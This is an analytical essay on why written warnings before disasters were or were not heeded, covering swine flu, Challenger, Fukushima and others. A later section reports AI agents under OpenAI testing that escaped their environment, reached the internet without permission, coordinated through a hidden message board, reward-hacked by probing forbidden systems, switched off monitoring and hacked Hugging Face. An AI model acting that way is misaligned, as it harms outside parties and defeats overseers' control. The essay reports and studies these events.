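CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on 10 March. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure aloud. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who was chairing, did not press the point. The group agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

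### Sencer's nine pages

Sencer wrote his memo for David Mathews, the secretary of health, education and welfare, but expected it to reach the president. The second fact he listed was that the new virus was related to the one implicated in the 1918 pandemic, which he said had killed 450,000 Americans. He then described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter.

He did not claim that the new virus was as deadly as the 1918 virus, and he did not estimate how likely it was to spread or to be severe. A repeat of 1918 required both. If an adviser thought there was a 2% chance of a pandemic and a 2% chance that such a pandemic would be severe, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If the adviser put each chance at 20%, it was 1 in 25.

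Sencer also gave his readers very little time. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for months. Sencer called the situation "go or no go", with about two weeks to decide. Officials did have to decide that quickly whether to make the vaccine, but Sencer combined this with the decision whether to inject anyone, which could have waited until summer.

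Sencer's memo offered four options, three of them presented so that they would be rejected. Against doing nothing, he argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Anyone who rejected his recommendation would have had to justify dismissing that argument if the memo leaked and people died. One of the officials who briefed Ford told Neustadt and Fineberg, "That memo's a gun to our head." Sencer's colleagues doubted that he had meant it as a threat and thought he was making the strongest case he could.

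Mathews asked about the probability, and a deputy told him it was unknown. He took this to mean more than zero, and thought that was enough, because no politician could tell voters afterwards that the odds had seemed too low to act on. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Within five days, a risk that most of the advisers had privately put at 20% or less was being described as a certainty.

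Fear of later blame had influenced the health officials too. A senior colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died after the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". CDC's staff foresaw trouble either way, because people would accuse them of crying wolf if they vaccinated and no pandemic came.

On 24 March Ford met a group of scientists, including the rival polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin. He asked for a show of hands, and everyone supported the plan. He then asked for objections and heard none, though one of the experts later regretted keeping quiet about his doubts. The organisers had not invited Alexander. Ford announced the programme that afternoon, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

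### Forty million injections

Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, which delayed the programme for months. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed since March. Cooper said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability was still unknown. By then most specialists sensed that the odds were dropping every week, but calling the probability "unknown" hid the decline, so Ford had no reason to reconsider.

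Congress hesitated over a bill that would make the federal government the defendant in the lawsuits. In early August, the press began reporting deaths from an unexplained respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. CDC ruled out swine flu within days, but the scare had increased support for the bill, and Congress passed it on 10 August.

Vaccination began on 1 October. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, after a flu injection. Denton Peterson, who ran the state's programme, telephoned CDC, where a physician showed no interest in an isolated case. Peterson found earlier reports of the same complication in the medical literature, and within a week heard of three more cases. CDC then surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found that the syndrome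 was more common among vaccinated people.

Cooper suspended the programme on 16 December 1976. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any previous flu season. CDC's data suggested that vaccination multiplied the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome by eleven, to about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of death was about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, those rates imply roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths, and the vaccine would have caused about nine in ten of the cases. That autumn, doctors confirmed one case of swine flu, in Missouri, that they could not trace directly to pigs.

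### Dismissal first, review second

Jimmy Carter's new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer before anyone had investigated the programme. His department decided at the end of January 1977 that Sencer had run CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. The news broke on 7 February, while Sencer was at a public meeting with Califano about the vaccine. Reporters assumed Califano had fired him on the spot, and a leading epidemiologist complained that Sencer had been "canned for doing his job". Cooper also left with the change of government.

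That month Califano asked Richard Neustadt, a Harvard scholar of the presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician at Harvard's school of public health, to review the programme. He wanted lessons for his own decisions and was not looking for anyone to blame. They offered their witnesses confidentiality and reported in June 1978.

Their first criticism was that specialists had been too confident in theories based on very little evidence. Kilbourne's eleven-year cycle was based on three dates. A longer historical survey found ten definite pandemics in 250 years, at intervals of 10 to 49 years. The belief that a pandemic always followed a new strain also had little support, because scientists could not isolate influenza viruses until the 1930s. A strain that infected a few hundred people and died out before then would have left no record.

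Neustadt and Fineberg also criticised the refusal to state probabilities. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having given no numbers, and many doctors thought it unprofessional to put a figure on something they could not test. Neustadt and Fineberg argued that numbers expose disagreement. If one expert says 2% and another says 20%, each has to explain why. When a colleague asked for estimates for an academic paper in 1976, some of the scientists involved were able to give them, but officials did not use them in making their decision.

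Neustadt and Fineberg's third criticism was that nobody had decided in advance what would make the government change course. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had made a similar point in June 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg thought Alexander's unanswered question should have been central to the decision. They wanted officials to list their assumptions publicly so they could later check which ones still held.

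Alexander also put his advice in writing, telling Sencer after an April meeting with state health officials that the government should make the vaccine but need not use it unless swine flu broke out again. He thought there would still be time for caution if no significant outbreak had occurred by September. So in this case, too, the recipient set aside a written warning. It was milder than Sencer's memo and predicted no catastrophe, but it gave a sign to watch for and a date.

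### The case for Sencer

Sencer and Donald Millar, who had managed the programme at CDC, defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that when lives are at stake, it is better to overreact than to underreact. The programme had cost $137 million, and a pandemic could have cost vastly more. They recalled officials' fear that the disease would spread faster than anyone could organise vaccinations. Kilbourne also stood by immediate vaccination, writing in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he had based his position on the science available in an unprecedented situation.

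A rough calculation favors vaccination over doing nothing. The fairly mild 1957 pandemic killed more than 60,000 Americans, so a 2% chance of another like it means about 1,200 expected deaths. Vaccinating 200 million people would have killed about 100, at the fatality rate CDC later estimated. The vaccine would have needed to prevent only about a tenth of the expected pandemic deaths to save more lives than it took.

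Alexander's alternative was to make the vaccine and hold it back, which would have kept much of the benefit and avoided most of the harm. Sencer's staff had rejected this because a vaccinated person needs two weeks to develop immunity, while air travellers could carry the virus across the country in less. Some sceptics claimed they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of another outbreak, which would have been too late for the first cities affected. But Sencer's programme also began too late for the kind of pandemic he feared most, since the deadly wave of 1918 had started in August.

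Sencer and Millar are less reliable on the memo. They wrote that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, though Sencer had put it near the top of the memo's list of facts. They also recalled that he had recommended the second of his four options, when he had recommended the fourth. They conceded that starting vaccinations because of the Fort Dix outbreak was open to serious debate.

### Blamed for acting

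Lawyers in Tokyo prosecuted TEPCO's executives for failing to act on an uncertain forecast, whereas Sencer lost his job after acting on one. The difference in outcome does not show that Sencer's warning was weaker. The seismologists' figures implied about a 0.2% chance per year of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. The vaccine advisers' lowest private estimate was about ten times as high for a single flu season. Those estimates were guesses, but the seismologists also had little data.

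The absence of a pandemic is weak evidence of who had judged the risk correctly. If the true chance was 2%, no pandemic would follow in 98 cases out of 100, and if it was 20%, none would follow in 80. The outcome therefore favours the lower estimate by only 98 to 80. Hindsight bias makes it feel like much stronger evidence, because people easily come to remember a pandemic that didn't happen as having been impossible.

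A fairer test of a criticism is whether it would still hold if events had gone the other way. By this test, Sencer can be criticized for tying vaccination to the deadline for eggs, but not for raising a false alarm, because a second outbreak would have made him a hero. Neustadt and Fineberg argued that a more limited response would have served the country well even if swine flu had returned. They admitted they were writing with hindsight, but Alexander had made much the same argument before anyone knew the outcome.

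The harm from a false alarm also depends on the precaution. If no tsunami had come, the higher sea wall at Tokai No. 2 would have wasted some money. A vaccine given to 40 million healthy people was almost certain to harm a few of them, so officials needed either stronger evidence or a point at which they could stop.

### A memo that allowed for being wrong

Sencer could have asked for the eggs in March and still protected himself and Ford. He could have given the range of his advisers' estimates, with separate figures for spread and severity, and reported that one adviser wanted to store the vaccine. He could also have recommended a second decision in September and named the finding that would trigger the injections, such as another outbreak of a given size.

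If he had written that the chance of a pandemic was perhaps one in ten, he would not have looked foolish when none came. Ford would have gained more, because in July he could have stopped short of mass vaccination on the grounds that the agreed condition had not occurred, without seeming to risk lives or abandon his own programme.

Probabilities alone would not have been enough. The FAA had a numerical estimate of future 737 MAX crashes but no threshold that required it to act. Officials can also use a low figure as an excuse to ignore a danger, which is one reason people who issue warnings may prefer words like "strong possibility". Agreeing in advance on a condition for acting helps with both problems, because it commits the recipient to act if the evidence of danger grows and lets everyone stand down if it does not.

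No laboratory test could show how deadly a new influenza virus would be, and Neustadt and Fineberg accepted that waiting for proof of a pandemic like that of 1918 meant waiting until some people somewhere in the world had died.

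## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: staff emails and investigations still open

David Sencer lost his job after pressing the American government to act on weak evidence. Executives at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, face the opposite complaint. According to The New York Times, two employees told them by email that the company was not monitoring its newest AI models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to come out on time.

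Months later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, found that 1,206 agents exchanged messages and more than 700 joined the attack. The agents took credentials, private code and some data, which did much less harm than any of the earlier disasters.

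### The emails and the reply

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman revealed the emails in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, published in The New York Times on 29 September and reprinted in full by DT Next. The reporters saw the messages in which the employees complained about monitoring. But the claims that no extra security followed, that workers had raised such concerns for months, and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly come only from employees whom the paper did not name because they had no permission to speak. The reporters did not make clear whether the executives' reply was also in writing.

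The Times did not print the emails, give their exact dates or name the executives who received them. According to its description, the employees warned of a weakness in OpenAI's tests but did not predict an attack on another company. Their emails resemble Ed Pierson's 2018 message about the Boeing factory, which described conditions that make accidents more likely.

The connection to what followed is stronger here than in Pierson's case. OpenAI has since written that its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for worrying behaviour, had focused on internal coding work, not research tests. It also claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This supports the employees, although OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the attack, and they may do worse against new kinds of behaviour.

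As far as outsiders know, the employees wanted better monitoring and security, and did not ask for an end to testing. Like watertight doors at Fukushima, these measures were cheap enough to justify on an uncertain warning. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, which gave the executives a respectable reason to test quickly, but not a reason to avoid monitoring the tests.

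Employees also told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. The story does not show that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails or wrote the reply.

The Times named its sources for complaints from outside the company. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company.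 Both reports concerned ordinary security flaws rather than agents, and the second came after the attack, but they lend some support to the employees' claim that OpenAI handled warnings badly.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took all security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on the flaws outside researchers found. He acknowledged "a need to move faster". In the statements The Times printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees. The newspaper disclosed in the story that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

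### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's records contain more specific signs of trouble than the emails, at least as the Times described them. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour back to April. Its investigators reconstructed much of this history after the attack, so only the three events that staff noticed before the break-in can count as warnings.

In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using what the company calls a message board, a shared software store where agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving one another notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI did not describe any response to either observation in its report.

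On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test that later led to the attack, and found that the agents were using the shared store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity caused the store to fail. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI told the software's developer about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board.

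According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July failure did not know about the message board. Yet colleagues had seen it in May, and on-call staff had identified it again eight days before the leaders needed to know. Information about Mihdhar and Hazmi was similarly divided among people in different offices before the September 11 attacks.

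The decision of 27 June may be excusable because models often find unintended ways to score well in tests. OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the vast majority of the cases it had observed. An employee on call could have taken the alert for another such case, as NASA's managers did with foam strikes. OpenAI didn't say how many similar alerts its staff handled, so outsiders cannot judge how much this one stood out. The response to the July discovery is harder to excuse, because responders by then had evidence that an attacker controlled a company system. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests within two days.

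The May sighting was perhaps the most valuable of the three. The research model that drove the attack was in training during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that agents sometimes earned rewards by probing systems they were not meant to touch, and that this behaviour became more common during training. If staff had stopped the runs in May, they might have closed the gap before the model learned to exploit it.

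After the attack, OpenAI also looked into a claim by ExploitGym's creators that some of its tasks might be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Nobody could have predicted an attack on Hugging Face from that alone, but removing those tasks or limiting how long agents could work on them would have been an easy precaution.

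OpenAI did not mention the employees' emails when it described the events leading up to the attack. It conceded that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate report on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to assess how the agents behaved, not what its managers had been told.

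OpenAI says that important information did not reach the right leaders, while the employees say that executives heard monitoring was weak and put the schedule first. The Rogers Commission and the House Science Committee differed in a similar way after Challenger. OpenAI and its employees may both be right, because the emails concerned monitoring in general and the sightings concerned particular agents. If so, the executives' conduct is harder to defend than either account suggests, since people who know that monitoring is poor have less reason to be reassured when they hear of no trouble.

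### Subpoenas, questions and a lawsuit

State officials acted first. In the week of OpenAI's report, Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A coalition of attorneys general also demanded more openness. Its statement, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, wrongly said that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, which the company had kept for internal research.

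In September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that he gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and asked for a wide range of documents. He complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report. He also cited recent public warnings by AI researchers that the technology could kill everyone, so written warnings played some part in his decision. The staff emails could hardly have influenced it, because the Times reported them almost three weeks later.

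Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once it knew its agents were misbehaving. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, argued that the company's own account supplied the evidence. That account does show that testing continued after staff noticed the behaviour. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk, and OpenAI says its staff did not yet understand the implications. The emails could matter here because they may show what executives knew about the quality of their monitoring.

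California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went furthest. He opened a formal investigation in September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety. No court has tested these allegations.

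Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI knew about the signs and carried on, or failed to notice them, perhaps through carelessness. Six days after suing, Bonta dropped the milder possibility, writing in a newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

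He also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI itself had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The CIA's inspector general used George Tenet's 1998 memo against him in a similar way. But general warnings about AI and hacking are weak evidence of whether a particular test environment is secure. The events of 5 July are better evidence because they showed that this environment had already failed. They made another escape foreseeable, though not necessarily an attack on this particular company.

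According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made 27 of these incidents public by the time he sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The figure of 80 comes from the company and does not mean 80 successful attacks. It is also weak evidence of foreseeability unless the dates are known, because only incidents that staff noticed before July could have warned them. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models obtained private data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, but his complaint describes such intrusions as ones that OpenAI and others identified after the Hugging Face attack.

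The staff emails would probably help Bonta most with his claim that OpenAI misled the public. If executives knew monitoring was weak while the company was promising constant oversight, the promise looks more misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission made a comparable argument when it fined Boeing for vouching for the 737 MAX. But Bonta may not have the emails. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

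Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Google, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed attacks by their own models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, because its security seemed very bad and its training practices sloppy, but that other companies were not much better.

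The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be only $400,000, although the court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how it tests its models. Those orders could matter far more to the company than the penalties.

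### Eleven weeks

The emails came to light quickly by the standards of the earlier cases.

| Disaster | Document | Time until it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Richard Cook's memo | 12 days | The New York Times |
| Columbia | Rodney Rocha's unsent email | Within seven months | At the latest, the accident board's report |
| September 11 attacks | The August 2001 brief | Eight months for its existence, 31 for its text | Journalists, then the White House under pressure from the commission |
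| Fukushima | The 15.7-metre calculation | Within ten months | TEPCO |
| 737 MAX | The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes | Nine months after the second crash | A House committee hearing |
| Hugging Face | The employees' emails | 11 weeks for their existence | Unnamed employees and The New York Times |

Only Cook's memo was reported sooner after the event than the OpenAI emails were. The Times printed the memo but only described the emails. OpenAI had published its own list of early signs about six weeks after the attack, before the Times reported on the emails.

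OpenAI employees took their complaint to the press when official investigations were only beginning, before investigators had established its context. The Rogers Commission could question Cook and the engineers under oath within weeks and compare their memos with thousands of other documents. Hawley and Bonta were still asking OpenAI for records in September, and Bonta said he was still waiting for most of them in November.

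### What had changed by December

OpenAI changed a good deal in the months after the attack, mostly in response to things its agents had done.

| Change | Date in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped ExploitGym and shut down the research model and its relatives | 20 to 29 July | The attack |
| Delayed major training runs and the release of Astra, its next model | By 26 August | The attack and, separately, Astra's capabilities |
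| Announced stricter isolation, wider monitoring and new rules for responding to alerts | 26 August | The attack |
| Paused training of its most advanced models | Late September | Another escape, and earlier ones that a review uncovered |
| Decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Security concerns raised by its researchers |

The wider monitoring is close to what the two employees had reportedly wanted, but OpenAI presented it as a lesson from the attack and did not credit them. The emails may still have influenced the remedy by getting colleagues to think about the problem beforehand, though no public evidence shows that they did.

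The new rule on alerts is the most promising of these changes. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Under this rule, the on-call staff of 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. On the night before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the motor would fail.

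The events of 20 September raise doubts about how well the new arrangements work. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. The Associated Press reported that Bonta also noted that OpenAI had said in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents can do that, better monitoring alone will not be enough.

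GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a warning that led to action. OpenAI's researchers objected to releasing the model, and the company held it back at a real commercial cost. But the researchers raised their objections after the attack on Hugging Face, and only days after OpenAI had disclosed another escape. The two employees had raised their concerns before either event, when executives had less reason to believe them.

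All these changes are company decisions that OpenAI could reverse. The pauses were meant to be temporary, so they are not reform. Bonta is suing under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which were not written for AI. If he wins, a judge could turn some of OpenAI's promises into binding orders. As of December, the case was only weeks old and no court had ruled on it.

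## What separates the warnings that led to reform from those that did not

By December 2026, the attack on Hugging Face had led to a lawsuit and new rules inside OpenAI, but no lasting reform. Governments created new agencies in response to the September 11 attacks and the Fukushima accident. People had given written warnings before all three events, so the existence of a warning cannot explain the difference.

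The table compares the seven cases. Where a case produced many warnings, it describes the ones that figured most in the later arguments.

| Case | How specific | Reached someone able to act | Remedy and cost | Disputed by experts | How it became public | Blame | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Named the seal; mentioned cold only late | Yes | Redesign, or wait for warmth; no price given | Yes | Newspaper, then testimony | Managers at NASA and Thiokol; no charges | New joint; safety office |
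| Columbia | Reported a foam strike of unknown effect | Yes | Military pictures; cheap | Yes; most engineers later accepted a reassuring analysis | Accident board | NASA as a whole; several managers moved | Changes to the tank; inspection in orbit |
| September 11 | Mostly vague; a few named suspects or flight schools | The vague ones did | None in the August brief; checks on schools in the Phoenix memo | Little open dispute | Journalists, then the White House | No individual, in the commission's report | Homeland security department; intelligence director |
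| Fukushima | Gave a wave height at the plant | Yes | Sea wall; about four years | Yes | TEPCO, after the accident | TEPCO and regulators; courts acquitted executives | New regulator; stricter rules for old reactors |
| 737 MAX | Named the fault; later predicted 15 crashes | Unclear | Software change; months of work | Only in internal exchanges | House committee | Boeing; a jury acquitted one pilot | New software; disclosure law |
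| Swine flu | Named the virus; gave no probability | Yes, the president | Vaccinate everyone; about $135 million | Mostly in private | Ford's announcement | Sencer, for acting | Nothing comparable |
| Hugging Face | Described weak monitoring | Yes, according to employees | Better monitoring; cost unknown | Unknown | Unnamed employees | OpenAI, in an undecided lawsuit | Company rules only |

Seven well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to show where a proposed rule breaks down.

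### Why recipients set warnings aside

A manager who receives a warning has to weigh it against the effort and expense of responding, often in a hurry. An investigator reads the same warning knowing what happened, and doesn't have to make that decision. The reasons people ignored a warning can therefore be quite different from the reasons it mattered later.

Poor communication explains less than some inquiries suggest. If the employees' account of OpenAI is right, the warning in five of the seven cases reached someone who could have acted on it. In the other two, the September 11 attacks and the 737 MAX, the most precise information stayed with mid-level staff, or at least cannot be traced any higher.

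The cost of acting on a warning explains more of the difference, though not all of it. Grounding an airliner or closing a power station is expensive, and whoever orders it has to defend the decision right away. Pictures of Columbia in orbit would have cost very little, but NASA's managers still declined them.

Those managers had a reason to feel safe, as did most of the others who were warned. Thiokol had calculated the maximum possible erosion of its seals. NASA's analysts had explained away the damage that their own software predicted. TEPCO had a lower estimate of wave height from an engineering society's method, and a Boeing engineer told a worried colleague that MCAS would shut itself off. These reassurances all came from qualified people, usually as technical judgements, so they were easy to prefer to an unproven fear.

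In *Warning about War* (2020), the political scientist Christoph Meyer and his colleagues Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat a warning of armed conflict as an attempt to persuade. They argue that its success depends on whether the recipient trusts the source and is willing to listen, as well as on the evidence. They also find that a warning is more likely to succeed if it suggests something the recipient can do.

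Sencer's swine flu memo fits this description well. He ran the responsible agency and offered a complete plan with a deadline. Richard Cook, a budget analyst writing about rocket seals, had none of these advantages. Roger Boisjoly fits less easily, because he was a recognised specialist who argued his case directly to his own company's managers and still lost. Sencer's warning was the most persuasive of the seven and the only one that did not come true, so persuasiveness is no guide to accuracy.

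Whether outsiders know about a warning may also affect the response. The owner of the Tokai plant, the American agencies of December 1999 and the readers of Sencer's memo all responded to warnings that outsiders knew about or might soon learn of. However, the Japanese seismologists also published their 2002 evaluation, and TEPCO took no precautions. Outsiders did not have TEPCO's calculation of what the evaluation meant for its plant.

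### Specific warnings and blame

A precise warning does not always lead to blame for those who ignored it. It did at TEPCO, where a calculation gave the wave height at a particular plant and three executives went on trial. At Boeing, engineers had asked about the exact fault that later caused two crashes, but prosecutors relied on vaguer messages about manuals and training. The 9/11 Commission had records of the botched search for two named hijackers but held no individual responsible. Sencer wrote a warning himself and lost his job over it.

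The rank of the person who knew may be a better guide. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of a book on the politics of crises, Boin, 't Hart and McConnell (2008) drew on case studies of 14 crises in nine countries. They argued that blame moves down the hierarchy if the people at the top had not heard about a danger, but that the aftermath can become a political crisis if leaders knew and were unwilling to act. This gives leaders an unfortunate reason to prefer not to be told. In the Challenger case, the Rogers Commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not heard the engineers' objections, and it directed its sharpest criticism at the managers below them.

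September 11 fits this pattern less easily. President Bush had received the August brief, yet Boin and colleagues record a surge in his popularity after the attacks. The public did not learn of the brief until eight months later, long after the surge began. The brief also contained no request for action, so Bush's critics could prove that he had been briefed, but not that he had refused to take any particular action.

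In *From 'Normal Incidents' to Political Crises* (2003), Annika Brändström and Sanneke Kuipers looked instead at how people describe a failure. They studied Sweden's response to suspected foreign submarines in its waters and the role of Dutch troops in the fall of Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces massacred thousands of Muslim men and boys in 1995. They asked whether people saw the events as a violation of core public values, whether they saw an isolated incident or a symptom of something larger, and whom they held accountable. According to Resodihardjo's *Blame Games* (2023), Brändström and Kuipers argue that a failure seen as an isolated incident usually leads to blame at the operational level, while one seen as a symptom of a larger problem draws attention to political or strategic leaders.

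In the 737 MAX case, the Justice Department treated the pilots' messages as misconduct by two employees, while the House committee treated the same messages as a result of commercial pressure from management.

But an explanation that spreads responsibility widely can spare the leaders too. The 9/11 Commission traced the failures before the attacks across many years and two presidencies, and Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's inquiry, attributed the Fukushima disaster partly to national habits. Readers who accept either account have little reason to demand that a particular official resign.

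The date at which an inquiry begins its chronology also matters. *What we do and do not know about public inquiries* (Goodwin, Clarry and colleagues, 2025) reviews 57 pieces of research, mostly about Britain. One study in the review found that a seemingly neutral chronology already suggests a story, and that reports can imply guilt by suggesting that people should have anticipated what happened. A history of the O-rings that began on the night of the teleconference would have portrayed Marshall's managers very differently from one that began with Thiokol's contract in 1973.

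Resodihardjo lists other influences on blame, including how much avoidable harm occurred, the reputation of those involved, and whether the same thing had happened before. The second 737 MAX crash supports the last of these, but the loss of Columbia does not. NASA had lost Challenger under similar management 17 years earlier, yet Boin and colleagues judged that NASA's leaders suffered less damage after Columbia than after Challenger.

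A specific warning seems to matter most after someone has decided to look for a culprit and needs to prove what the culprit knew. It has much less influence on the decision to look for one.

### Remedies and reform

Several reforms came from earlier proposals. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security along lines the Hart-Rudman commission had proposed before the September 11 attacks, and NASA's redesigned booster joint used a metal lip that the agency had ordered before the Challenger accident. These cases alone do not show that a warning should always come with a remedy.

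The swine flu memo is a counterexample to the theory that warnings lead to reform when they propose a remedy. It had the most complete remedy of the seven warnings but led to no comparable reform. Boeing's 2012 simulator result came with no proposal, yet Congress later required manufacturers to disclose such results. Amy Zegart's count of intelligence studies is stronger evidence against the theory, because the government had taken no action on most of their recommendations before the September 11 attacks.

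Having a remedy ready apparently affects what a government adopts more than whether it adopts anything. The Hart-Rudman plan had led only to another review before the September 11 attacks, but afterward it was available to politicians who wanted to act quickly.

Even remedies that official inquiries propose after a disaster are often not carried out. Researchers for an Australian royal commission traced 288 recommendations from 67 earlier inquiries and rated 48% as fully implemented, 16% as partly implemented and 21% as not implemented, according to People with Disability Australia's *Report on the implementation of recommendations from previous inquiries released*. Stark, Punter and Zarrabi tracked 444 recommendations from six Australian royal commissions, interviewed people with an interest in each commission, and concluded that governments had not extensively implemented the recommendations.

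In *Left on the shelf* (2020), Alastair Stark, a public policy researcher at the University of Queensland, compared inquiries in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain to test the common belief that political elites bury recommendations they dislike. According to Goodwin and colleagues, he found more practical obstacles. Some recommendations reached front-line services that lacked the capacity to carry them out, and others changed so much along the way that little of the original remained.

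The British review of the 2007 floods, led by Sir Michael Pitt, avoided some of these problems by costing its recommendations and providing a guide to carrying them out. The government set up a centre where flood and weather forecasters work together, and officials credited it with giving earlier warnings during the severe winter floods of 2013 and 2014. The officials were judging their own reform, but farmers' representatives and a flood charity also praised the improvement. But people who run inquiries and focus on practical recommendations like this may leave out more fundamental criticisms that they expect governments to reject.

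UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes* (2024) summarises the findings that a House of Lords committee on public inquiries published in September 2024. Witnesses told the committee that patient deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire might have been less likely if the government had carried out the recommendations of a 2001 inquiry into deaths in Bristol. They also said the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 might never have happened if officials had made the changes recommended in 2013 after a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block. The Institute for Government's *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change* adds that the inquest into the 2005 London bombings found that nobody had implemented a recommendation for better emergency radios, made after the King's Cross station fire of 1987.

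An unimplemented recommendation is itself an unusually strong documented prior warning, because it comes from an official body, proposes a remedy and is addressed to someone with the power to act. The Rogers Commission's report served as this kind of warning in the Columbia inquiry. If governments do not act even on these warnings, it is unsurprising that an engineer's memo often fails to prompt action.

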